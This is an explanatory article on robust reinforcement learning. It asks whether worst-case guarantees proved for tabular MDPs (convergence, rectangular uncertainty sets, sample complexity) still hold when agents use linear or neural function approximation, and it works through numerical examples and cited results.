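# Do robustness guarantees proved for small tabular reinforcement learning hold in large environments with function approximation?

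## What is proved in a table, and what it would mean for it to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Robust reinforcement learning also requires that the agent's behaviour hold up when something differs from training. The physics of the environment may change, a sensor may give a wrong reading, or the agent may have learned from a different batch of experience. Theorists have proved a good deal about each case, mostly for environments so small that the agent can keep a separate number for every state. Robots and video games have far too many states for that, so agents there use formulas with adjustable parameters, usually neural networks. Many premises of the theorems then fail or become impossible to check.

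### States, policies and values

Almost all of the theory starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state.

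The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that a policy is best only relative to a choice of γ. Many theoretical papers drop discounting and add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length H, the horizon; 1/(1 − γ) corresponds roughly to H in the discounted version. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total when the agent, starting in state s, takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that knows the best achievable Q can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in each state.

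A small example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, which the Czech Technical University uses as a teaching demonstration, shows what these numbers look like. The world is a 5 by 5 grid with four moves and γ = 0.9. Any move from state 6 leads to state 10 and gives a reward of 10, and any move from state 16 leads to state 18 and gives a reward of 5. Bumping into a wall gives −1, and all other moves give 0. The best plan from state 6 is to jump to state 10, walk four steps back and repeat forever. This gives a reward of 10 every five steps, so the value of state 6 is 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4. A cell one step away is worth 0.9 times as much, about 22.0. The value table has 25 such numbers, one for each state, and the action-value table has 100, one for each move in each state.

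In the tabular setting, states and actions are finite and few enough that the learner can store a number for each state-action pair. The table makes learning easier because the learner can visit every entry and correct one without changing the others. It can also represent any value function, since each entry can take any value.

None of this holds with function approximation. In the linear version, the designer describes each state-action pair by d numbers, its features φ(s, a), and the learner estimates Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of them. It therefore has d weights to learn, however many states there are. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the table is a special case in which d equals the number of state-action pairs and each pair has a feature that is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. A neural network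 learns its own features from raw input. For example, the network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) takes in processed images of a game's screen and outputs an estimated value for each action.

In either version, changing the weights to correct the estimate in one state also moves the estimates in others. This sharing is deliberate, since it lets an agent act sensibly in states it has never seen, but it also causes problems. Jin and colleagues observe that in a large environment the neighbourhoods of most states are never visited during learning, and that if the true value function is not linear, a linear learner stays wrong even with infinite data. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that function approximation adds error to the values, weakens convergence guarantees, and makes stability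 depend heavily on the choice of approximator and its settings.

### How fast the table grows

Dividing a continuous environment into cells can produce a table too large to fill. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a standard test environment, simulates a one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. Eleven real numbers describe its state: the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals, which is coarse for a robot that has to balance, gives 10¹¹ cells. Each action consists of three torques, so allowing three levels for each torque gives 27 actions. The table then has 2.7 trillion entries and takes up about 11 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Time is a bigger problem than memory. The robot makes one decision every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, so trying each entry once would take nearly 700 years of simulated time.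 Doubling the number of intervals for each of the eleven numbers would multiply the number of cells by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

The cells are also only approximately states, because two postures in the same cell can lead to different cells a moment later. The discretized problem therefore doesn't have the Markov property exactly. Finer cells reduce this error, but they are practical only in low dimensions.

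An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels and 128 colours, which allows 128³³⁶⁰⁰ possible images, a number with about 70,800 digits. Shrinking the picture hardly reduces the number. The usual input to a network is a stack of four grey images of 84 × 84 pixels, and with 256 shades of grey the number of possible stacks still has about 68,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are random noise that no game will ever display. The console has 128 bytes of memory, as the Farama Foundation's *Environments* documents, and *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats those 1,024 bits as the true underlying state. They allow at most 2¹⁰²⁴ states, roughly 10³⁰⁸, and a game reaches only some of them.

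So the same game has 10³⁰⁸ states or 10⁷⁰⁸⁰⁰, depending on what one calls a state. Either number makes a bound that depends on the number of states useless, and the difference between them suggests that the count was never a good measure of how hard the game is to learn. Castro argues that an Atari screen is an observation, not a state, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. Stacking four frames only partly fixes this. Theorems about MDPs that assume the agent observes the state therefore lose that premise when applied to such an agent, even if it uses no neural network.

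### Three properties that share the name "robust"

The nominal environment is the one that generates the training data. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks, sorts disturbances relative to the nominal environment by whether they affect the agent's observations, its actions, or the environment's dynamics and rewards. Most of the tabular guarantees that matter here concern two of these kinds of disturbance or a property of a different sort.

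One guarantee is good return when the dynamics change. For example, a robot might train with a torso of length 0.3 and then have to walk with one of length 0.5, or on a floor more slippery than the one in the simulator. The dynamics that might occur form an uncertainty set around the nominal transition probabilities, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. The agent still observes the true state throughout.

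Another kind of robustness is good return under corrupted observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this with an adversary that changes what the agent observes. When the true state is s, the adversary picks a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), typically of states near s, and shows it to the agent. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. For example, a faulty GPS reading does not change where a car is, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall.

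The remaining property belongs to the learning algorithm and not to any one policy. Run the algorithm twice in the same environment, on independently sampled data: does the same policy come out? Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, let the two runs share their internal randomness r (the same random seed, in effect) and call algorithm 𝒜 ρ-replicable if

Pr[𝒜(D₁; r) ≠ 𝒜(D₂; r)] ≤ ρ

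for independent data sets D₁ and D₂. A related notion, list complexity, asks only that the output fall in a short fixed list of policies.

None of the three kinds of robustness implies either of the others, as toy examples show. Suppose an environment has two states, where action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, action 2 gives 1 in the second, and the wrong action gives nothing. The policy that always chooses correctly collects the full reward at every step whatever the transition probabilities are, but an adversary that swaps the two observations reduces its return to zero. Conversely, an agent that ignores its observations and always goes left will reach a goal at the left end of a corridor even if its observations are corrupted, but it will fail if the transitions change so that going left leads into a pit.

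Replicability is also a separate property. A program that ignores its data and always returns the same policy is perfectly replicable, however bad the policy. A learner can also return equally good policies on every run without being replicable. Suppose the 5 by 5 grid had two interchangeable buttons for every move. Each optimal policy would then have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) versions, all equally good under any change of dynamics or sensor fault that treats the buttons alike. A learner that presses whichever button has the higher estimated value would return a different version nearly every time.

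Researchers make the same distinctions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) warns against confusing its setting with robustness to changed transition probabilities, and Eaton and colleagues call their own work "orthogonal" to the robustness literature. The gridworld agent in the 2021 paper uses exact tables and no function approximation, yet an adversary that shifts its reported position by one cell can repeatedly drive it into a trap. When a deep agent fails under sensor noise, then, the cause may be the network, or it may be a policy that was already fragile without one.

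### Four claims inside the word "transfer"

In the strongest sense, a tabular guarantee transfers to the hopping robot if the theorem still holds there unchanged. Some results are candidates because they don't depend on the size of the table. For example, one of the bounds in the 2020 paper on corrupted observations has a constant that depends on the largest reward and the discount factor, but not on the number of states. Other results don't qualify because of their assumptions. Eaton and colleagues, for instance, assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite and "not too large".

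To judge whether a guarantee transfers, we check whether its proof still holds in the large environment, then calculate the values it gives there. The second step is necessary because a theorem can remain true but become useless. For example, a data requirement proportional to the number of state-action pairs is as valid for a discretized Hopper as for the grid, but for Hopper it amounts to trillions of transitions.

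Researchers also have to specify which MDP the theorem is about. Castro notes that two popular software libraries end an Atari episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others do not. Researchers who believe they are studying the same game may therefore be studying two different transition functions.

A weaker claim is that the theorem holds under new assumptions, with some other measure of complexity in place of the state count. In the linear MDP of Jin and colleagues, where rewards and transitions are linear in the features, the feature dimension d replaces the state count. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) proposes a more general measure for the robust case, the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. Supporting a claim of this sort takes both a proof and some reason to think that the assumptions describe an environment people care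 about and that the new measure is small there. A proof can't supply that reason, and for a neural network it may be very hard to find. It is at least reassuring when the old theorem is a special case of the new one, because the new theorem then extends the original guarantee rather than replacing it with a different one.

The claim may instead be that the algorithm still works when a network replaces the table, though nobody has a theorem for that version. This situation is common. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025), for example, describes an earlier method as "Tabular theory; neural function approximation is empirical". Experiments are the right evidence for such a claim if they measure the property in question. This is difficult for worst-case return, because testing a disturbance gives only an upper bound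 on the worst case, never a lower bound, so a weak adversary makes the agent look more robust than it is. For replicability, similar scores across runs are not enough, since two quite different policies can get the same score.

Benchmark comparisons also have more ordinary problems. Castro collects cases in which tuning did more than the mathematics of the method to determine which algorithm performed best. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a rigorous comparison will often need more computing time than researchers have. A good result under this reading is also weak evidence for the stronger readings, because an agent can perform well in an environment that violates every premise of the theorem that inspired it.

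The most modest claim is that only an idea carries over, as a heuristic. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example. Its tabular planner takes the first action, in a fixed order, whose estimated value is within some tolerance of the best. The proof that runs will agree depends on the algorithm drawing this tolerance at random from a carefully chosen range. In the experiments with deep networks, the experimenters vary the tolerance by hand, so that argument no longer applies, even though the rule for picking actions is the same.

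To support a claim like this, an experimenter has to remove the borrowed component, see what changes, and check that any gain is in the property the theory guarantees. If the planner raises an agent's average score, that is not evidence that two training runs produce more similar policies.

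## What robust planning guarantees when every state can be listed

Good return under changed dynamics has the most complete tabular theory of the three kinds of robustness. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the subject to a 1973 paper. The standard results come from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

### The robust MDP and its update

A robust MDP is an ordinary one with an uncertainty set 𝒫 in place of the single P. The robust value of a policy is its return under the member of 𝒫 that is worst for it, and the task is to make this value as high as possible:

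max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V^{π,P}(s).

The uncertainty set may reflect a designer's guess about how far a simulator is from reality, or the statistical error in probabilities estimated from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build the set from data as a confidence region and pick the policy with the best worst-case performance over it. With confidence at least 1 − β, that policy does no worse in reality than its calculated worst case.

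Suppose an adversary picks the transition probabilities from 𝒫. The set is (s, a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair independently of its choices for the others. Formally, 𝒫 is then a product of separate sets 𝒫(s, a), much as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows the choices for different actions in the same state to depend on each other, but not the choices for different states. In *Robust dynamic programming*, an early version of the 2005 paper, Iyengar (2002) proved that under rectangularity the main results of dynamic programming, which computes values by repeated one-step updates, have robust counterparts.

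The robust Bellman operator T performs one such update. It takes a table V of value estimates and returns a new table:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

An ordinary update averages the values of the next states using the nominal probabilities, and this one uses the worst permitted probabilities.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent is either running or has failed permanently, the failed state has value 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent running with probability 0.95. Action b gives a reward of 0.6 and never fails. Always choosing a has value 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 6.90, and always choosing b has value 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6.00.

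If the adversary can move 0.1 of probability, but only among outcomes that occur in the nominal environment, action a keeps the agent running with probability 0.85 and its value falls to 4.26. Action b has only one possible outcome, so the adversary can't affect it. If the adversary can also move probability to outcomes that never occur in the nominal environment, b fails with probability 0.1 and its value falls to 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 3.16.

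| Permitted disturbance | Always a | Always b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.90 | 6.00 | a |
| Move 0.1 among outcomes already possible | 4.26 | 6.00 | b |
| Move 0.1 to any outcome | 4.26 | 3.16 | a |

The same amount of probability moves in both disturbed cases, so the choice between the actions depends on whether the designer counts a failure that nobody has observed as possible. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) rule out such outcomes in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, arguing that noise should not make a system do the impossible. In their example, a grid-world agent that moves one cell at a time should not start jumping several cells. Ruling out unobserved outcomes is reasonable for such jumps, but less so for falls by a robot that has not yet fallen over in a simulator. In a small table, the designer can decide which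 outcomes are possible for each state-action pair, but this is not practical for the 2.7 trillion pairs of the discretized Hopper.

The usual ways of measuring distance settle it without asking. Total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, lets probability go anywhere. With a radius of 0.1 it gives the last row of the table. The chi-square divergence sums the squared changes after dividing each by the nominal probability:

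χ²(p, p⁰) = Σ (p(s′) − p⁰(s′))² / p⁰(s′).

The chi-square divergence is infinite for any distribution that puts probability on an outcome with p⁰ = 0, so a chi-square set never allows new outcomes. With a radius of about 0.21, it gives the middle row. The choice of uncertainty set therefore determines the action.

### Why repeated updates converge

An update is a contraction if it brings any two tables closer by a fixed factor. To see that T is a contraction, let V and W be any two tables, and let δ be the largest difference between them in any state.

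1. For fixed probabilities p, the average of V exceeds the average of W by at most δ, because no single entry of V exceeds the matching entry of W by more.
2. Let q be the worst probabilities for W. The adversary could also use q against V, so the worst average of V is at most the average of V under q. By step 1, that is at most the worst average of W plus δ.
3. Multiplying by γ and adding R(s, a), which is the same for both tables, shows that the updated value of each action under V exceeds its updated value under W by at most γδ.
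4. This applies to the action that is best under V. Its updated value under W can't exceed (TW)(s), so (TV)(s) ≤ (TW)(s) + γδ.
5. The same argument with V and W exchanged gives (TW)(s) ≤ (TV)(s) + γδ. The two updated tables therefore differ by at most γδ in every state.

So exactly one table V* satisfies TV* = V*, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error after t updates by γᵗ/(1 − γ) when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the table starts at zero. By this bound, 66 updates bring every entry within 0.01 of its limit when γ = 0.9, and 917 do when γ = 0.99. In the two-action example with only known outcomes, the first four estimates are 0, 1, 1.77 and 2.35. The update selects a for the first five rounds and switches to b in the sixth, when the estimated future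 value is large enough to be worth protecting.

This proof does not depend on the number of states, so the contraction factor is γ for both a 5 by 5 grid and Hopper. With a table, the algorithm can carry out the update exactly in every state, but an approximator that can only roughly fit the new values may lose the contraction.

Each robust update also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it includes a minimisation. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write that this severely limits the size of the problems people can solve, and they develop faster algorithms for rectangular sets. Shi and colleagues reduce the search over all next-state distributions to a search over one number per state-action pair. For some sets, Kumar and colleagues turn the robust update into an ordinary update minus a penalty, with the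 same amount of computation up to logarithmic factors. For a total variation set of small radius σ that permits any outcome, the penalty is γσ times the gap between the highest and lowest values in the table. Finding that gap takes one scan of the table, but in a large environment it requires finding the worst state anywhere, including states the agent has never been near.

### What rectangularity buys, and what it costs

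Grand-Clément proves the contraction for any closed uncertainty set, rectangular or not. Rectangularity is needed to interpret the limit V* as a worst-case return over 𝒫. The update chooses the worst transitions separately in each state. A rectangular 𝒫 contains every combination of these choices, so a single member of 𝒫 produces all of them at once, and V* is a return that can really occur. Without rectangularity, the updates converge just as quickly, but to a value that is too pessimistic because it is the answer for a larger set that includes the missing combinations.

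Physical disturbances usually link states. A robot whose torso is 0.5 long instead of 0.3 has the longer torso in every posture, but a rectangular set that covers this change also contains a robot whose torso changes length as it moves. Similarly, a cyclist riding out and back in a steady wind might need ten minutes for the leg against it and five for the leg with it, so the trip takes 15 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set also allows the wind to reverse between legs, so its worst case is 20 minutes, and a policy built for that case is designed for a trip that a steady wind can't produce.

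Keeping the realistic uncertainty set makes planning computationally hard. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that solving a robust MDP with a general uncertainty set is NP-hard, according to Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*. A fast method for all such problems would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades.

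Even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and coauthors, starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is also NP-hard. That problem asks whether a tour of n cities joined by one-way roads can visit every city exactly once and return home. In the proof, each city becomes a state, and the agent has no choices and receives a reward of 1 each time it is at home. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each city must sum to 1, as usual, but so must the probabilities on the roads into each city.

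With this extra condition, the expected time between visits home is at most n steps. The adversary tries to make these visits as rare as possible, but it can lower the return to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the agent comes home exactly every n steps, which requires a full tour. For five cities and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.44 if a tour exists and higher if none does, so computing it determines whether the map has a tour.

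The condition on entering a city links the states, because the more probability arrives from one city, the less can arrive from the others. Without this condition, the uncertainty set is rectangular, and the adversary's task becomes an ordinary MDP with the adversary as the agent, which value iteration solves easily.

The problem remains hard even when the uncertainty set is small. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studies finite-horizon problems with only two possible sets of transition probabilities. Finding the best deterministic policy based on the current state and time is already NP-hard. If the policy may randomise, the objective has local optima that are not global, and a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at one. Finding one policy for both a light robot and a heavy one is a problem of this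 type.

One exception is the r-rectangular set, studied in Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), *Robust Markov Decision Process*, in which the transitions of all states are mixtures of a few shared factors that vary independently. But Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that whenever dynamic programming can solve a non-rectangular model, there is a rectangular set under which each policy has the same worst-case value as in that model. The advantage of the non-rectangular model is that it describes the uncertainty more naturally.

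Links can also mean that a policy does better by randomising and remembering what happened. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the agent returns to the start after each visit. The adversary decides at the outset which action is the good one. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that looks only at the current state chooses each action with equal probability every time and is worth 2.37. A policy that chooses at random only the first time, then uses the result to pick the good action from then on, is worth 4.29. A table with one entry per state cannot store that memory. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, some policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises is optimal, so such a table is enough.

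### How many transitions the learner needs

So far we have assumed that the nominal probabilities are known, but a learner has to estimate them. Its sample complexity is the number of observed transitions it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Shi and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses. Their algorithm draws N samples for every pair, estimates the nominal probabilities by counting, puts an uncertainty set of radius σ around the estimates, and repeats the robust update until it converges.

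Write S and A for the numbers of states and actions, and ε for the permitted gap to the best robust value in any state. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the following numbers of transitions are enough:

- ordinary learning: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)
- total variation set: SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, σ} · ε²)
- chi-square set: SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

Learning a policy that is robust in total variation never requires more data than ordinary learning, and often requires less. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, it requires a twentieth as much. At the same γ, chi-square robustness with σ near 1 requires 100 times as much data as ordinary learning, and a matching lower bound proves that no algorithm can avoid this increase.

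The discount comes from a property of the worst case. In a total variation set, the adversary can send the agent from anywhere to the worst state with probability σ. Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest robust values. A good state can be better than the worst one by at most one reward now, plus what survives of the gap at the next step:

D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)D, so D ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γσ).

With γ = 0.99, the gap between state values can be as large as 100 without an adversary, but only 4.8 with one at σ = 0.2. When all states are worth nearly the same, errors in estimating where an action leads matter less. The robust problem is easier because the adversary removes most of the advantage of good planning.

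A chi-square adversary can't make impossible outcomes possible, but it can make rare ones much more likely. It can raise a nominal probability p to as much as p + √(σp(1 − p)). With σ = 1, a failure that nominally happens once in 10,000 tries can happen about once in 99. The learner therefore has to detect an event that appears only about once in 10,000 samples of the same state-action pair. If the event never appears in its data, the learner will treat the action as completely safe.

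Suppose γ = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value. If we set the unknown constant to 1 and ignore logarithms, the bound for total variation is 1,000 transitions per state-action pair. Taxi, a standard test in which a cab on a 5 by 5 grid collects and delivers a passenger, has 500 states and six actions.

| Environment | State-action pairs | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|
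| 5 by 5 grid | 100 | 100,000 |
| Taxi | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Hopper, ten intervals per number | 2.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Atari memory, one action only | up to 10³⁰⁸ | up to 10³¹¹ |

With γ = 0.9, Hopper would need nearly 700,000 years of simulated experience to plan about ten decisions, or 0.08 seconds, ahead. Raising γ to 0.99 extends that to 0.8 seconds but requires 100 times as much data. At 1,000 transitions per state-action pair and with Hopper's 27 actions, a budget of a billion transitions covers about 37,000 states. That is enough for a robot described by four numbers, each divided into ten intervals, but not for one described by five.

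A better proof would not change this much. Shi and colleagues already removed a factor of S from the best earlier bound, which grew with S²A. For the discretized Hopper, that is a factor of 10¹¹. Their lower bound for total variation matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every table of a given size. Any further large improvement requires assuming that the environment has structure that a table does not capture.

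The bound still grows with the number of state-action pairs, SA, when the agent learns from a fixed data set. In that setting, Shi and colleagues replace SA with 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data that falls on the least-visited state-action pair. The shares add up to 1, so μ is at most 1/(SA), which makes 1/μ at least SA and the bound no better than before.

The generative model is a strong assumption too. A program can usually place a simulated cab in any cell, but nobody can repeatedly start a physical robot in mid-fall at a chosen speed. Dong and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent starts each episode in the same state, acts in the nominal environment, and is judged by its policy's worst-case performance. For (s, a)-rectangular sets they prove a bound of order H⁴S²A/ε², where H is the length of an episode, so the factor of S returns. They also assume that every next state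 has positive nominal probability. They suspect this assumption could be removed, but for now it excludes even an ordinary grid, where the agent can only reach neighbouring cells. Without a simulator, an agent never sees outcomes that occur only under the disturbed dynamics, and learning about such outcomes can take an extremely large amount of data.

### Tests in small environments

Dong and colleagues also show that in some environments, the policy that is best under the nominal dynamics does worse than random actions under the worst case, so robust planning may be worth the effort. They test their algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with three wall cells on the diagonal and a reward in the far corner. In training, a move succeeds with probability 0.9. In testing, they disturb the transition probabilities by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in summed absolute difference, which shifts at most 0.15 of the probability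 to other outcomes. The robust learner collects more reward than its non-robust counterpart at all three levels. They call the experiment preliminary, and they constructed the disturbances themselves rather than computing the worst case.

In *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics*, Guha (2023) does compute a worst case, by searching after every round of training for the transition matrix that is worst for the current policy. The test again uses a 5 by 5 grid, with a reward of 10 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Each uncertainty set contains the matrices within a fixed distance, from 0.1 to 0.5, of a random starting matrix. Because this limit applies to the whole matrix, the sets are not rectangular. The shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, much like that of an existing method.

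Guha says the theory behind this needs only a convex uncertainty set, provided the gradients meet a condition that is supposed to hold in the tabular case. The uncertainty set in the Hamiltonian cycle proof is also convex, so a method that quickly found the worst case for every convex set would solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Unless P = NP, the gradient condition must therefore fail for some convex sets, or hold only with enormous constants. The 25-state experiment can't reveal such cases.

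*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) has the largest tests. Its uncertainty set, called R-contamination, lets the adversary send the agent to any state with probability R, and the nominal dynamics apply otherwise. In the two-action example with R = 0.1, action a is worth 4.34 and action b is worth 3.16. The tests use Taxi and MDPs with randomly generated transitions, called Garnet problems. On two sizes of Garnet problem, one with 12 states and 6 actions and the other with 20 states and 10 actions, the robust method matches the ordinary one at R = 0 and has a much better worst-case return when R is positive. It also does better on Taxi, where a variant of it beats a method that alternates between training the agent and training an adversary.

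The Garnet results are weaker evidence than they look. As Wang and Zou describe the rewards, the agent gets 1 for taking the first action in the first state or the second action in any other state, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the rewarded action gets 1 at every step, wherever the transitions lead. This policy is optimal under any dynamics, so the ordinary learner and the robust learner share an optimal policy. The robust learner's lead must come from faster or better training, not from a trade-off between nominal and worst-case return. In Taxi, where the reward depends on getting to the right place, maximizing nominal return and maximizing worst-case return can require different policies.

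In one of these experiments, Wang and Zou replace the table with neural networks. On a Garnet problem with 30 states and 20 actions, they use one network with 15 hidden units for the policy and another with 20 for the values, and the robust version again does better in the worst case. They describe the method as scalable to large state spaces. But each value update needs the worst value over all states, because the adversary would send the agent to the state with that value. With 30 states, this takes 30 evaluations of the value network. For Hopper, it means searching an eleven-dimensional space for the input that gives the network's worst output. The search might not find that input, and the robot might never be able to reach the state it represents.

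## Whether worst-case value updates still converge with approximation

Worst-case updates converge in a table because three conditions hold. The algorithm can carry out the update exactly in every state, and the update is a contraction with factor γ. If the algorithm learns from observed transitions, its estimate of each new value is also right on average, so sampling errors cancel out over many rounds.

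Function approximation violates the first premise because a learner with d weights can't store a separate value for every state. After each update, it instead adjusts the weights to fit the new values as closely as it can, usually by least squares. This fitting step is a projection, written Π. One round of learning is then the robust update T followed by Π, and convergence depends on the combination, ΠT.

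### Two states and one weight

Suppose an environment has two states, one action and no rewards, and the next state is always equally likely to be either one. A single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so a learner with a single weight w estimates their values as w and 2w. Both true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

The ordinary update gives both states the same new value, γ times the average of w and 2w, or 1.5γw. No single weight fits that value in both states unless w is zero. The least-squares choice is

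w_new = (1 × 1.5γw + 2 × 1.5γw) / (1² + 2²) = 0.9γw.

Each round multiplies the weight by 0.9γ, so it shrinks to zero.

Now let an adversary move probability s, at most 0.5, from one next state to the other. If w is negative, the second state has the lower value, so the adversary raises its probability to 0.5 + s. The average next value becomes (1.5 + s)w, and the fit gives

w_new = γ(0.9 + 0.6s)w.

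With γ = 0.95 and s = 0.3, the factor for a negative weight is 1.026, so the weight moves further from zero every round and is 13 times its original size after 100 rounds. A positive weight still shrinks, because the adversary then favours the first state and the factor is 0.684.

One round of updating shows how the fit undoes the contraction. Starting from w = −1, the estimates are −1 and −2. The exact robust update gives −1.71 in both states, so the largest error falls from 2 to 1.71, consistent with the tabular proof. The fit then chooses w = −1.026, which gives estimates of −1.026 and −2.052. The error in the second state is now larger than at the start, because the fit increased it by more than the discount had reduced it.

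The fit also increases that error in the ordinary case, but the updates still converge because they shrink the root mean square difference between two sets of values, with each state weighted by how often the nominal environment visits it. Neither averaging over next states nor a least-squares fit with the same state weighting can increase this distance, so discounting ensures that each update reduces it. This guarantee no longer applies under the adversary, because the second state comes up 80 percent of the time but still counts for only 50 percent in the data and the fit. If the data came from the adversary's dynamics, each update would multiply the learned weight by 0.905, so it would shrink.

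Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* that robust methods are necessarily off-policy, meaning they learn about one distribution of experience from data drawn from another. Off-policy learning with approximation can be unstable even without an adversary. Collecting data under the worst dynamics does not easily solve this, because those dynamics depend on the values the agent is still learning. In the example, the worst dynamics switch from one state to the other when the weight changes sign.

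### Limits on the discount factor

The earliest repair rules out adversaries strong enough to cause this. Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, and in an earlier version called *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013), combined the robust update with linear features. Their convergence proof for evaluating a policy π assumes that some number β below 1 satisfies

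γ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ β P̂(s′ | s, π(s))

for every P in the uncertainty set and all s and s′, where P̂ gives the transition probabilities behind the data. No permitted disturbance may therefore raise any transition probability by a factor of more than β/γ.

The proof changes one step of the tabular argument. In that step, the updated values of a state under two different estimates differ by at most γ times the average difference between those estimates under some permitted P. The condition allows the proof to replace this bound with β times the average difference under P̂, so ΠT again contracts in the visit-weighted distance, now by a factor of β. Roy and colleagues show that the error of the resulting values, in that distance, is at most the error of the best possible fit divided by 1 − β.

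In the two-state example, the condition requires γ to be below 1/(1 + 2s).

| Probability moved, s | Factor on a negative weight at γ = 0.95 | Example converges for γ below | Condition requires γ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.912 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 0.2 | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.714 |
| 0.3 | 1.026 | 0.926 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.140 | 0.833 | 0.500 |

The condition is stricter than this example needs, but Tamar and colleagues knew of no weaker one that works for general features. They also show that the updates can diverge if the condition fails in a single state, even when the learner stores that state's value exactly.

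At commonly used discount factors, the condition allows an adversary to increase probabilities only slightly. At γ = 0.95 the adversary can raise a probability by at most about 5 percent of its nominal value, and at γ = 0.99 by about 1 percent. The condition is harder to satisfy when the set allows large relative changes to rare events. A chi-square set of radius 0.1 lets the adversary raise a probability of 0.01 to about 0.041, which requires γ to be below 0.24. If the set allows an outcome that never occurs in the nominal environment, P̂ is zero and no positive discount factor satisfies the condition. This rules out total variation sets in any environment where some state can't follow another, which is true of nearly every physical environment.

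The condition does not apply to transitions that end the episode, and Tamar and colleagues used this exemption in their test on American put options. Such an option gives its owner the right to sell a stock at a fixed price at any time before a deadline, so the only decision is when to stop. If the condition holds for the policy that never stops, it holds for every policy. The experiment modelled a price that moves up or down by a fixed factor at each step, and the uncertainty set was a confidence interval for the probability of an upward move. Over 200 repetitions, the robust policy earned more than the ordinary one in the bad outcomes and less in the good ones. The problem is convenient because its state is just a price and a time, and with only two outcomes per step the worst case is one end of the interval.

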